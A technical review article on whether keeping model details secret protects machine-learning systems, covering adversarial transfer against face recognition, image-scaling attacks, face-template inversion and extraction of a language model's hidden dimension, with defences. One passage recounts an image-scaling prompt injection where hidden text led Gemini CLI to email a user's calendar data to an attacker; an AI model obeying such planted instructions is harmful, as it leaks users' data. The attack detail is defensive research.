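| Face mask | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The gain varies widely by attack and system, which the averages don't show. Eyeglass frames against FaceNet succeeded at rates of 0.13, 0.16, 0.90 and 1.00, in the order of the columns. Knowing the architecture raised the success rate of stickers from 0.01 to 0.92 against FaceNet, but only from 0.04 to 0.08 against ArcFace101. The digital attack on ArcFace50 gained nothing from it, succeeding at a rate of 0.87 without any knowledge and 0.81 with the architecture. Each system had only 100 test photographs, one per person, so that six-point drop could easily be chance, but the 91-point gain for stickers against FaceNet could not.

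The digital attack gained so little from knowing the architecture because using an ensemble of surrogates made up for not knowing it. In a test where the attacker had the training photographs, attacks built on the best single surrogate with a different architecture fooled ArcFace50 at a rate of 0.55, and attacks built on four together reached 0.90. For eyeglass frames on FaceNet, the ensemble raised the rate only from 0.09 to 0.16. The ensemble used against ArcFace50 included the other two ArcFace networks, so even the attacker with "no knowledge" had two closely related models.

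The appendix to *FACESEC* shows that impersonating a particular person, such as an employee with access to an office, is much harder than avoiding correct identification. Knowing the architecture raised the success rate of digital impersonation from 0.23 to 1.00 on FaceNet and from 0.18 to 0.69 on ArcFace18. But hiding the weights was enough to protect four of the five systems against impersonation using accessories. These attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time even when the attacker knew the architecture, compared with at least half the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the system.

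An office door would normally use an open-set system, which compares feature vectors and can enrol people who were not in its training data. Tong and colleagues found such systems more vulnerable to attackers with no knowledge who wanted to avoid recognition. The success rate of eyeglass frames against FaceNet rose from 0.13 in the main test to 0.54 in the open-set version, and that of stickers against VGGFace rose from 0.05 to 0.56. However, the digital attack's success rate against FaceNet fell from 0.83 to 0.55. These rates count every failure to recognise the person as a success for the attacker, including any that would have happened without an attack.

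### Did the attacker also share the weights?

Tong and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters significantly more than the training data. But in their main test, they started each network from a public face recognition model with the same architecture, added a final layer for the 100 people, and continued training. Neither the paper nor its appendix describes a different starting point for the surrogates, so an attacker who "knew the architecture" probably began with the same weights as the owner.

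The experiment also understates the value of the data to an attacker. The attacker who did not know the training set still had other photographs of the same 100 people, and nobody hid the much larger collections used to train the public models.

One comparison in the appendix comes closer to isolating the effect of the architecture. The researchers trained a second open-set FaceNet on a different collection of photographs, and digital attacks made on it fooled the original 94% of the time, compared with 55% for the attacker with no knowledge. Knowing the architecture therefore seems to help a digital attack even without shared starting weights, though the evidence comes from a single pair of models. But stickers transferred poorly in the open-set tests even when the architecture matched. This suggests much of the jump from 0.01 to 0.92 in the main test came from the shared weights, although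 the two tests also differ in other ways.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested shared weights directly by training 352 image classifiers from 21 public networks and attacking each classifier using only the public network it started from. The attack changes a picture until its feature vector points away from the original picture's, and it requires no knowledge of the owner's classes or later training. On average, it did at least as well as attacks made on surrogates trained from the same public network with the owner's whole recipe except the batch size, so knowing the rest of the recipe added little once the attacker had the starting weights.

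The attack also did much better than a query-based attack, though the query-based attack was allowed only 10 queries per picture. Owners can gain some protection by retraining every layer. Attacks from retrained surrogates succeeded almost as often as white-box attacks when the owner had trained only the final layers, but did much worse when the owner had retrained the whole network.

### Later attempts to separate the causes

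Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) made the most careful comparison in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 programs to detect manipulated pictures of faces, one for each combination of six networks, two kinds of pretraining (general pictures or face recognition) and five sets of training data. An attack succeeds if a manipulated picture passes as authentic. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rises when the surrogate and target share one property, with the others held fixed. Unlike AutoAttack, CW-EOT looks for changes that survive small rotations, shifts and noise.

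| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |

Under CW-EOT, which transferred better overall, pretraining and data mattered more than the network. Attackers gained little from learning only the target's family under either attack. Even the figures for the exact network may include some effect of shared weights, because the two detectors also had the same pretraining in 40 of the 90 comparisons behind each figure. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) similarly advises attackers to vary how their surrogates were trained before varying the family, and treats the exact architecture as secondary.

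Attacks made with a single surrogate chosen without knowledge of the target had an average success rate of 7% with AutoAttack and 20% with CW-EOT. When Mamede and colleagues counted a picture as vulnerable if any surrogate's version of it worked, the average rose to 64%, even though they excluded surrogates that shared the target's network or full training data. That is an upper limit for an attacker who can make 60 to 80 attempts per picture, depending on the target.

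In face recognition, *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024) lists eight earlier attacks built using a network called IR152. They fooled IRSE50, which has a related architecture, 2 to 3.5 times as often as they fooled FaceNet or MobileFace. The comparison does not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, pass each picture through an image encoder. Some owners reuse a public encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use a version of CLIP, while Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL have their own encoders. In a preliminary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), an attack designed for CLIP succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP and 39% to 52% of the time on three other encoders. Those encoders also differ from CLIP in training, so the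 drop can't be attributed to architecture alone.

Owners of commercial models usually keep their encoders secret, but attackers have made progress without knowing them. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports 81.4% success against leading multimodal models with three public surrogates and 60.0% with one, while an earlier method reached 46.2% with three. These rates depend on how closely the model's answer must match what the attacker wanted. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), raising the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 cut an older attack's success against closed models from 2–22% to 0.2–6%. Transfer also depends on the attacker's goal. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* cites earlier findings that images designed to bypass one vision-language model's safety rules do not work on others.

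### When hiding the architecture helps

Hiding the architecture hinders an attacker most when the owner has trained an unusual network from scratch, so that no public model closely resembles it. Secrecy also helps the owner when the attacker gets only a few attempts or can alter only a small part of the picture, since ensembles of substitute models barely improved attacks using stickers and eyeglass frames.

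An attacker gains little from knowing the architecture if the owner started from popular public weights, because the attacker can include the likely candidates in an ensemble. The gain is also small if the attacker can change every pixel and any wrong output will do. An attacker who can query the target may need only a few outputs to find out which surrogates resemble it, and may be able to identify the architecture from the outputs or from the hardware.

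## Does hiding the input size protect a model?

Hiding the input size protects a model from image-scaling attacks only until the attacker finds out the size, which took between about 50 and several hundred queries in published tests. Most image networks accept one of a handful of common sizes, so hiding the size conceals little information. In an image-scaling attack, someone who knows the size and the method the software uses to shrink pictures to it makes a picture that people see as a sheep and the network receives as a wolf. The attack requires no knowledge of the architecture or the weights, but it fails if the attacker has the size wrong.

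### How one picture can hide another

Photographs are usually much larger than a network's input, so the software has to discard most of what they contain. Suppose a service shrinks an upload of 896×896 pixels to 224×224. The simplest method, called nearest neighbour, keeps every fourth pixel of every fourth row, or one pixel in sixteen. An attacker can put an image of a wolf in those pixels and leave a sheep in the rest. The full-size picture then looks like a slightly grainy sheep, but the network receives a scaled picture that shows only the wolf.

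Other methods blend neighbouring pixels, but the same trick often works. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, the study that brought the attack to wide attention, observed that common image libraries scale in one direction first and then in the other. The whole step is therefore two matrix multiplications,

$$D = L \cdot A \cdot R,$$

where *A* is the uploaded picture, *D* is what the network receives, *L* combines rows and *R* combines columns. In the example, *L* has 224 rows and 896 columns, and each of its rows contains a single 1 and 895 zeros. An attacker can find both matrices by running a public library on a black test picture with a white diagonal, because the result shows the weights themselves.

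The attacker then takes a harmless source picture *S* and a target picture *T* for the network to receive, and looks for the smallest change Δ that satisfies

$$\min \|\Delta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left| L\,(S+\Delta)\,R - T \right| \leq \varepsilon \ \text{ in every pixel.}$$

This is a standard type of optimisation problem that does not involve the network. The attack would still work on a model that resisted every adversarial example, because the picture the model receives really does show a wolf.

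Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out when the attacker can hide the change from people. Let β be the scaling ratio, which is 4 in the example, and σ the width in pixels of the window from which the method computes each output pixel. The share of pixels that scaling reads is at most

$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

In OpenCV and TensorFlow, two popular libraries, σ was 1 for nearest neighbour, 2 for bilinear scaling and 4 for bicubic scaling, whatever the ratio. At a ratio of 4, bilinear scaling reads at most a quarter of the pixels, while bicubic scaling can read all of them. At a ratio of 8, the limits are a sixteenth for bilinear and a quarter for bicubic. The attacker can usually raise the ratio by uploading a larger picture.

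If the ratio of upload size to input size is a whole number in TensorFlow, or an odd whole number in OpenCV, the scaling window sits exactly on one pixel and gives its neighbours a weight of zero. Bilinear and bicubic scaling then read no more pixels than nearest neighbour does. An attacker who knows the input size can therefore pick an upload size at which a library's bilinear and bicubic methods give the same result, without knowing which of the two the service uses.

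### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose the attacker prepares the 896×896 picture for an input size of 224, but the service uses 256. The ratio is now 3.5, and nearest-neighbour scaling that rounds down reads rows 0, 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 21, 24 and so on. The wolf is in every fourth row, starting from row 0, so only two of every eight rows that the service reads contain wolf pixels. The same is true of the columns, so one output pixel in sixteen comes from the wolf, and the network receives a picture of a sheep with a few scattered wolf pixels.

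Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, tested how much the input size matters with 1,000 pairs of pictures. He hid one picture of each pair in the other, producing a 2000×2000-pixel image that would show the hidden picture when scaled down to 299×299. The Inception network, which uses that size, gave the hidden picture's label 86.6% of the time, about as often as it labels ordinary pictures correctly. VGG-16, which uses 224×224, almost never gave the hidden picture's label.

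This is good evidence that a secret input size can stop the attack, with two reservations. First, VGG's accuracy on the visible pictures fell from 71.3% to 34.3% because parts of the hidden pictures got into the scaled result, so an attacker who will accept any wrong label can do a lot of damage even with a wrong guess at the size. Second, an attacker can cover more than one guess with a single large picture. Lohn made one that showed a sloth at full size, a shark at 299 pixels and a boat at 224.

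### Finding the size used by four cloud services

Xiao and colleagues tested how long commercial image-labelling services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent could keep their input size and scaling method secret. They assumed the size was between 201 and 300 pixels, the library was either OpenCV or Pillow, and the method was nearest neighbour, bilinear or bicubic. That makes 100 × 2 × 3 = 600 possible settings, or about 9.2 bits.

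They used the attack itself to check the guesses. Each test picture was a large white square with four regions, containing a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat. Each animal would appear only under a different guessed setting. If the service returned "zebra", the zebra's setting was right, and if it detected no animal, all four guesses were wrong. Adding more animals to each picture would have reduced the number of queries, but smaller animals are harder to recognise. With four to a picture, the full search took 150 queries and at most several minutes, and would cost 15 cents at $0.001 a call.

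| Service | Inferred input size | Inferred method |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 227×227 | OpenCV, bilinear |
| Baidu | 256×256 | OpenCV, bicubic |
| Aliyun | 224×224 | OpenCV, bilinear |
| Tencent | 224×224 | OpenCV, bilinear |

The secret was even easier to guess than 9.2 bits implies, because all three sizes are common. An attacker who started with 224, 227, 256 and 299 would have had only 24 settings to test, and could have fit them into six pictures.

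The researchers then hid the same sheep in 935 photographs from 17 categories, none of which included sheep or similar animals. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label for all of them. Azure, which returns several kinds of description, tagged more than 60% of the pictures as "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

These figures don't show how many of the pictures would have fooled a person. The photographs measured 800×600 pixels, so the ratios were only between about 2.3 and 3.6. When Quiring and colleagues showed such pictures to 36 people, most of the hidden images went unnoticed only at ratios above 5. Visibility matters less if nobody looks at the pictures, but the attack is most useful when somebody does, for instance to get a banned image past both an automatic filter and a casual viewer.

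Xiao and colleagues reported the problem to all four companies. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and began working on a fix, and Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers. TU Braunschweig (2020) quoted Konrad Rieck, one of Quiring's co-authors, as saying that nobody had yet reported a real-world attack.

### Cheaper query attacks

Knowing the size also helps an attacker who isn't trying to hide a whole picture. Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump make random changes to an image, and if the attacker makes them at full size, most of each change falls on pixels that the service ignores.

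*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) measured the waste on a ResNet-18 network. The table gives the average size of the change that HopSkipJump needed to produce any wrong label. The three rows with scaling used pictures of 1024×1024 pixels.

| Step before the network | Attacker ignores the step | Attacker knows the step |
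|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Nearest neighbour to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Bicubic to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 |

An attacker who doesn't know the scaling step needs a change 4.2 to 4.6 times as large. The *k*/*n* rule for random directions predicts about the same factor, since the square root of 224²/1024² is 1/4.6. In a test with another label-only attack, the change stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries, and the attacker who ignored the scaling step never caught up with the one who knew it.

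An attacker who knows the resizing step can run an ordinary attack on a picture already at the network's input size, then compute the smallest change to the full-size picture that produces the same result when scaled down. For nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker only has to copy the altered pixels back to where they came from. Sitawarin and colleagues found that their weakest attack with this knowledge beat the strongest one without it, and they concluded that getting the preprocessing right matters more than using a better attack.

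Hiding the input size therefore gives some protection until an attacker works it out. Sitawarin and colleagues showed how to test a guess at the size using only the model's labels. The attacker first searches for two pictures that differ by one brightness level in a single pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Both pictures are so close to the boundary between the two labels that almost any further change will flip one of them. The attacker then alters the pictures in a way that would make no difference after scaling if the guess were right, so a flipped label means the guess was wrong.

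They tried this on public models on Hugging Face, where they could check the answers, using ten models for each type of preprocessing.

| What the attacker has to find | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Any input size from 200 to 800 pixels, and the method | 632 |
| One of the typical sizes and methods | 49 |
| How much of the edge the service crops | 52 |
| JPEG compression quality, from 50 to 100 | 70 |

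About 40 of the 49 queries go into making the pair of pictures, so finding a typical size takes only about nine more. If a service applies several steps, the attacker can find them one at a time because each can be checked separately. An unusual size such as 431 raises the total to several hundred queries, but the attacker can use the answer for every later picture. The queries are nearly identical, though, so a detector that compares queries might notice them.

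Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, reached a similar result by steering HopSkipJump's random changes towards the pixels that scaling reads. With 10,000 queries and a fixed limit on the size of the change, this raised the success rate from 36% to 74%. They also tested 100 pictures on a Tencent image service, using 3,000 queries per picture, which cost $1.18. The new attack succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 21.8% for an ordinary attack on small pictures. Tencent had promised a fix after the earlier study, but at least this service still used a scaling method that attackers could exploit.

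A model's owner can't easily change an input size that has leaked. Changing the scaling method takes little more than a line of code, but Gao and colleagues warn that it can reduce accuracy and may require retraining the model. An attacker then needs another few dozen queries to work out the new setup.

### Hidden text for AI assistants

Many newer models accept pictures of various sizes, but the input size can still matter because the software around them often shrinks large uploads. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated an attack on assistants that can read text in pictures and act on it. The hidden image is a written instruction that appears only after scaling.

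In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. An instruction hidden in the picture made the assistant e-mail data from the user's calendar to the attacker. This worked because the user had connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that links applications, and the default configuration approved every action without asking. The company that ran the demonstration also got hidden instructions through to Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and an assistant called Genspark.

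To find each system's scaling method, the researchers sent it test patterns such as checkerboards, concentric circles, stripes and slanted edges. Every method distorts these in its own way, for instance by blurring an edge or adding false colours, and even two libraries' versions of bilinear scaling differ. The researchers could usually identify both the method and the library from the distortions. The post shows that the attacks were possible on these products, but it doesn't report how many queries the identification took or how often the attacks succeeded.

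The input size may be harder to hide with an assistant than with a classifier, because an assistant is designed to describe what it receives. A classifier can only return a label, so Xiao and colleagues had to encode their guesses about the size as animals.

### Scaling that weighs every pixel

Owners can also remove the weakness, so that knowing the input size no longer helps an attacker. Quiring and colleagues tested their defences against attackers who knew the scaling method, the input size and the defence.

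The simplest defence is a scaling method that uses every pixel. Area scaling divides the picture into blocks and replaces each block with its average. Suppose an attacker wants to turn a 4×4 block of pixels with a brightness of 50 into an output pixel of 150. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker only has to raise one pixel by 100. With area scaling, the attacker has to raise all sixteen by 100 or turn about half of them white, and either change is easy to see.

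Quiring and colleagues tried both kinds of change. The network always received the intended picture, but that picture was also plainly visible at full size. In the version that changes as few pixels as possible, the attacker had to alter about half the pixels in most pictures, and never fewer than 28%. Choosing a source picture that already resembled the target did not help enough.

The Pillow library's bilinear and bicubic methods offer similar protection because their windows grow with the scaling ratio. Participants in the study noticed every picture hidden for these methods. When the researchers limited the attack to changing two pixels strongly and the others only slightly, it failed almost entirely. Pillow's nearest-neighbour method remained vulnerable.

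These defences can reduce accuracy and slow down scaling. Lohn switched on antialiasing, a TensorFlow option that makes scaling read more pixels. The hidden pictures then had no more effect than chance, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about two percentage points because scaling blurred them slightly. Scaling a large picture this way can also take orders of magnitude longer, though this matters less for most services because running the network usually takes much longer than scaling.

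For owners who can't change their scaling method, Quiring and colleagues proposed a filter that runs before scaling. It finds the pixels that scaling will read and replaces each one with the median of its neighbours. This restored the original classification for at least 99.6% of the attack pictures and made almost no difference to ordinary ones. To beat the filter, an attacker had to change about 40% of the pixels around each pixel that scaling reads, and even changing 20% left obvious traces.

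Gao and colleagues later reported circumventing the median filter, along with three detectors. Hiding a wolf in a sheep requires large changes to the pixels that count, while an adversarial example requires only small ones, and a median is easy to shift slightly. But the filter still removed most of the advantage that the attacker gained from the scaling step. With 10,000 queries, their attack succeeded 39% of the time against the filter, compared with 74% without it and 33% for an ordinary attack on small pictures.

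The only defence Gao and colleagues couldn't get past replaces each important pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour. It doesn't depend on keeping the choice secret, because averaged over all possible choices it gives every pixel the same weight, as area scaling does. However, it reduces accuracy somewhat. They recommend using a robust scaling method from the start instead of adding a filter to a weak one.

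Robust scaling does not fix the network's own weaknesses. An attacker who knows the input size can still search for an adversarial example at that size and enlarge it, but can no longer hide the change in pixels that barely affect how the full-size image looks to a person.

### Detecting hidden pictures

Some owners need to detect attacks, for example because they collect training pictures from the internet. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, describe how an attacker can hide a small black square in falsely labelled training pictures. The square appears only after scaling, so people who check the pictures don't see it, but the network learns to give the false label to any picture that contains it. The attacker may well be an insider, and the owner can't keep the input size secret from insiders.

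Xiao and colleagues had suggested comparing the distribution of brightness before and after scaling, which changes a lot when scaling turns a sheep into a wolf. Quiring and Rieck found that this test misses the black square, which is too small to change the distribution much. They also made the test less effective at detecting larger changes by adjusting the hidden picture's brightness values to match those of the visible one.

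The regular spacing of the altered pixels is a better sign of an attack. It produces peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum, and the defender knows the input size, so can calculate exactly where they should be. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, detected every attack that replaced the whole picture in this way, without false alarms, and reached an accuracy of about 90% for small hidden squares. An attacker who adapts to the test can suppress the peaks. A second test, which repairs the pixels that scaling reads and checks how much the picture changes, withstood such attackers, so the researchers recommend using both.

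### Limits on uploads and previews

A service can also cap the size of uploads. If the cap is low enough, the scaling ratio stays too small to hide anything well. Trail of Bits goes further and recommends not shrinking pictures at all. Xiao and colleagues consider this practical when all pictures come from one kind of sensor, but not for websites whose users upload photographs of every size. A service that accepts only one size also has to tell its customers which one, and this reveals the model's input size.

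The office door from the earlier example already has this protection, because an intruder in front of the camera can't set individual pixels. The risk returns if the company lets employees enrol by uploading a photograph. Even then, the detector first crops and rotates the face, and the attacker would have to predict both steps exactly.

Where scaling is unavoidable, Trail of Bits advises showing users the picture that the model receives. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size version instead, so even a careful user could not have noticed the hidden text. A preview is easy to add, but it doesn't help when a filter checks millions of uploads and nobody looks at them. For assistants, the company's main recommendation is to require the user's explicit approval before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action. This also protects against instructions hidden by means other than scaling.

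## Does hiding the feature dimension protect a model or its users?

The feature dimension is even easier to guess than the input size, because only a few values are common. The version of FaceNet that researchers attack most often represents a face with 128 numbers, and many ArcFace models use 512. In *The Many-faced God*, Tan, Zhou and Li (2021) attacked four models that used 128, 512, 1,024 and 1,792 numbers. Hiding which of these four values a model uses withholds at most 2 bits of information, and less in practice because so many recent models use 512.

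Anyone who steals a template can work out the dimension from its size. A 2,048-byte template could hold a vector of 512 four-byte numbers or 1,024 two-byte numbers, but only the correct reading gives plausible values. Many systems scale every vector to length 1, for example, so the squares of the numbers should add up to 1. Encrypting the template hides the numbers but usually leaves its size almost unchanged.

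Knowing the dimension lets an attacker rule out some networks, but it does not tell them what the individual numbers mean. Suppose an owner multiplies every feature vector by the same rotation matrix *R*. A rotation leaves angles unchanged,

$$(Ra)\cdot(Rb) = a\cdot b,$$

so the system recognises people exactly as well as before, although all the stored numbers are different. Two networks trained separately can differ in much the same way by accident. If secrecy protects a stolen template at all, it is therefore the secrecy of the encoder, the network that turns a face into a vector, that matters.

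### Rebuilding a face from a stolen template

Template inversion reconstructs a face from its feature vector. An attacker who steals the vector can use this to see what the enrolled person looks like, or present the rebuilt face to the system to impersonate them.

In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the attacker has stolen some templates and can run the encoder on any picture, perhaps after buying the same software. The attacker does not know the encoder's design or weights and has no photographs of the enrolled people. They generate artificial faces, run them through the encoder, and train a second network to reconstruct each face from its template. Given a stolen template, this network produces a picture of a person who was not in its training data.

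Mai and colleagues tested the attack on FaceNet with LFW, a standard collection of photographs from the web. They set the threshold so that the system would accept 0.1% of strangers. It accepted 95.20% of the rebuilt faces when it compared each one with the photograph used to make the template, and 58.05% when it compared each one with a different photograph of the same person. On a second collection, the rates were 74% and 38%.

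The higher rates apply to an attack on the system that lost the templates. The lower ones apply to an attack on another system where the victim is enrolled and which uses the same encoder, or on the original system if the company responds to the theft by photographing everyone again without changing the encoder. All of these rates are for an attacker who can feed a picture directly into the encoder. At an office door, the attacker would have to print the picture or make a mask.

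An encoder can give a rebuilt image nearly the same features as the original photo even if the image doesn't look much like the person. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) therefore uses a separate recognition network to check whether a rebuilt face matches the original, which is a better test of the harm to privacy.

Owners can't protect templates the way they protect passwords. A website can store a hash of a password, a scrambled version that cannot be reversed, because the user types the same password every time. Two photographs of one person never give exactly the same vector, and a tiny difference produces a completely different hash. An owner can encrypt the templates instead, but the system must decrypt them to compare them, so an attacker who gets into the running system may be able to read them. In 2017, according to Mai and colleagues, almost all vendors stored templates without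 any special protection, though some kept them in dedicated hardware, as Apple did on the iPhone X.

### Recovering a template from match scores

An attacker may not need to steal the template. Some systems show the person in front of the camera how well their face matched, and Tan and colleagues found a self-service machine at a Chinese immigration office that displayed this score to 16 digits. Suppose the attacker claims to be an employee and presents a series of other faces. If *v* is the employee's template, $e_i$ is the vector of the *i*-th face, and both have length 1, each cosine score $s_i$ gives one equation:

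$$e_i \cdot v = s_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, d.$$

*v* contains *d* unknown numbers, so *d* independent equations determine it exactly. A similar calculation recovered every template almost perfectly from 128 scores on FaceNet, which uses 128-number templates and measures distances instead of cosines.

Far fewer scores are usually enough, because face vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. With two queries, Tan and colleagues recovered a vector that FaceNet accepted about 40% of the time, and with 20 queries they succeeded every time. Against a version that uses 512-number vectors, 39 queries reduced the average error to a tenth of the acceptance threshold. Quadrupling the dimension did not make the attack harder, so not knowing the dimension would hardly hinder an attacker.

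These results require the attacker to run the target's encoder on the test faces. Tan and colleagues also used the 128-number FaceNet as a surrogate for the 512-number one. The best average error, reached after 34 queries, was 1.03, below the smaller model's acceptance threshold of 1.28. The different dimensions did not prevent the attack, but the researchers measured the error in the surrogate's vector space, which is weaker evidence of what the target would accept. The faces they rebuilt from these vectors no longer looked like the victims.

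The target accepted 93% of faces rebuilt from accurate vectors of 128 numbers, 97% at 512, 99% at 1,024 and 94% at 1,792. These rates show no sign that either short or long vectors are safer. Knowing the weights of the 128-number FaceNet raised its acceptance rate by only about one percentage point. Training the network that rebuilds the faces took about 20,000 photographs and six to seven hours on one graphics card.

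Tan and colleagues expect that hiding the score would probably solve the problem, although an attacker could still keep trying faces until one passes. Rounding the score would not help much. With 60 queries and scores cut to two decimals, the average error rose from 0.022 to 0.066, still far below the threshold. A stricter threshold would keep out more of the rebuilt faces, but it would also reject employees more often. At a setting that rejected 36% of genuine attempts, 49% of the rebuilt faces still passed.

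### What an unknown encoder is worth

Keeping the encoder secret used to be an effective defence for stolen templates. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-FTI*, built an inverter that adds information about the eyes, nose and mouth to make rebuilt faces more detailed. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, tested it and three other recent inverters, all trained on ArcFace vectors. At a threshold that admits 1% of strangers, nearly every face rebuilt from an ArcFace template passed, but when the template came from any other encoder, only about 1% passed, roughly the same rate as for strangers.

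Shen and colleagues trained a new inverter on templates from five encoders, which they chose to represent five ways of arranging faces in the vector space. The inverter has a separate network for each encoder, and another network that estimates which encoder's templates the input most resembles and weights the five outputs accordingly. It pads each template with zeros to 1,024 numbers so that it can accept different lengths, and hiding the dimension would therefore have no effect on it.

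The table compares results on LFW at a threshold that admits 0.1% of strangers. An encoder counts as known if the attacker could use its vectors for training. The figures for Dai and colleagues' method come from Shen and colleagues' tests.

| Inverter | Encoder | Accepted against the same photograph | Accepted against another photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | known | 95% | 58% |
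| Dai and colleagues | known | 99% | 63% |
| Dai and colleagues | unknown | about 0.1% | under 1% |
| Shen and colleagues | known | 88–99% | 41–57% |
| Shen and colleagues | unknown | 25–37% | 15–17% |

An older inverter in the same tests reached 98% against another photograph with a known encoder. An unknown encoder still reduces the danger considerably, but a thief with 1,000 templates could expect to rebuild several hundred usable faces.

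The inverter's success on unknown encoders is surprising, because if an encoder's vector space were rotated at random relative to those of the five known encoders, a single template would give the inverter no usable information about the face. The seven unknown encoders must therefore have shared something with the known ones beyond the general shape of their vector spaces. Shen and colleagues do not identify what it was, so the result may not extend to an encoder that a company trained independently.

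A thief can also try to identify the encoder. If they know which template belongs to one employee and have that employee's photograph, they can run the photograph through the popular public encoders and compare the results with the template. Usually, only the right encoder gives a close match. The thief can then train an inverter for that encoder.

### Translating an entire database

A thief with a large database may need neither the encoder nor a photograph. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this for text encoders, which companies use to search documents by meaning. Their attacker has the stored vectors, a separate encoder and a collection of unrelated English texts, and knows nothing else about the documents except that they are in English.

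The method, vec2vec, relies on different encoders placing similar texts close together. The two sets of vectors therefore form clouds of roughly the same shape, and vec2vec learns to lay one cloud over the other. It trains a translation network to meet several conditions: translated vectors should be indistinguishable from real vectors of the attacker's encoder, translating a vector there and back should return the original, and similar texts should stay similar after translation. The training data never includes the same text encoded by both encoders.

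In a test of the translation, the nearest match to each translated vector among 8,192 texts was the correct one 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of encoders. For the best pair, a standard text inverter then recovered some information from 80% of 50 company e-mails. An e-mail counted if a language model judged that the rebuilt text revealed anything about it, such as a name or the subject of an expense report.

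The attack needs a lot of vectors. In one test, the translation found the right text 1% of the time with 10,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million. It was also less reliable on unfamiliar material, with rates between 1% and 60% on medical records for encoders built on different base networks. CLIP, which also learned from images, produces 512 numbers, while the other encoders in that test produce 768. Translations from CLIP found the right text 72% of the time for one encoder and almost never for two others. A difference in dimension therefore does not prevent translation, though CLIP's different training may make it harder. Training the translator is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) approaches the same task with linear transformations, which are much simpler than neural networks.

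Jha and colleagues did not test their method on face templates. If it works on them, a national identity database would have more than enough templates to be at risk, but an office with 200 employees would have far too few.

### Finding the hidden dimension of a language model

Language models have an internal vector much like a face recognition system's feature vector, and its length is called the hidden dimension. To choose the next token (a word or part of a word), the model multiplies this vector *h* by a matrix *W* to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit:

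$$z = Wh.$$

A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while *h* may have only a few thousand numbers. Whatever the prompt, the resulting list of scores is a linear combination of the *d* columns of *W*. An attacker can therefore find *d* by collecting outputs until new ones are linear combinations of earlier ones.

Take a model with *d* = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. In the equation below, the columns of *H* are the internal vectors for four prompts, and the columns of *Q* are the four outputs:

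$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{W}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&3\\0&1&2&1\end{pmatrix}}_{H}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&3\\0&1&2&1\\1&1&3&4\\2&-1&0&5\end{pmatrix}}_{Q}.$$

The attacker sees only *Q*. Its third column equals the first plus twice the second, and its fourth equals three times the first plus the second. Only two columns are independent, so the matrix has rank 2, and the attacker concludes that *d* is 2.

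Real outputs contain rounding errors, so none is an exact combination of the others. The attacker instead calculates the singular values of *Q*, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sharp drop after the *d*-th. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Their estimates were within one of the true dimension for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

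Commercial services did not return all the scores. In early 2024, OpenAI's interface gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, which is useful for blocking unwanted words. A large enough bias *B* moves any token *i* into the top five. If *r* is the token that was originally the most likely, and *y* stands for the reported log-probabilities, then

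$$z_i - z_r = y_i - y_r - B.$$

Repeating this for other tokens gives their scores relative to one another, which is all the attacker needs.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues applied the method to five of its models.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
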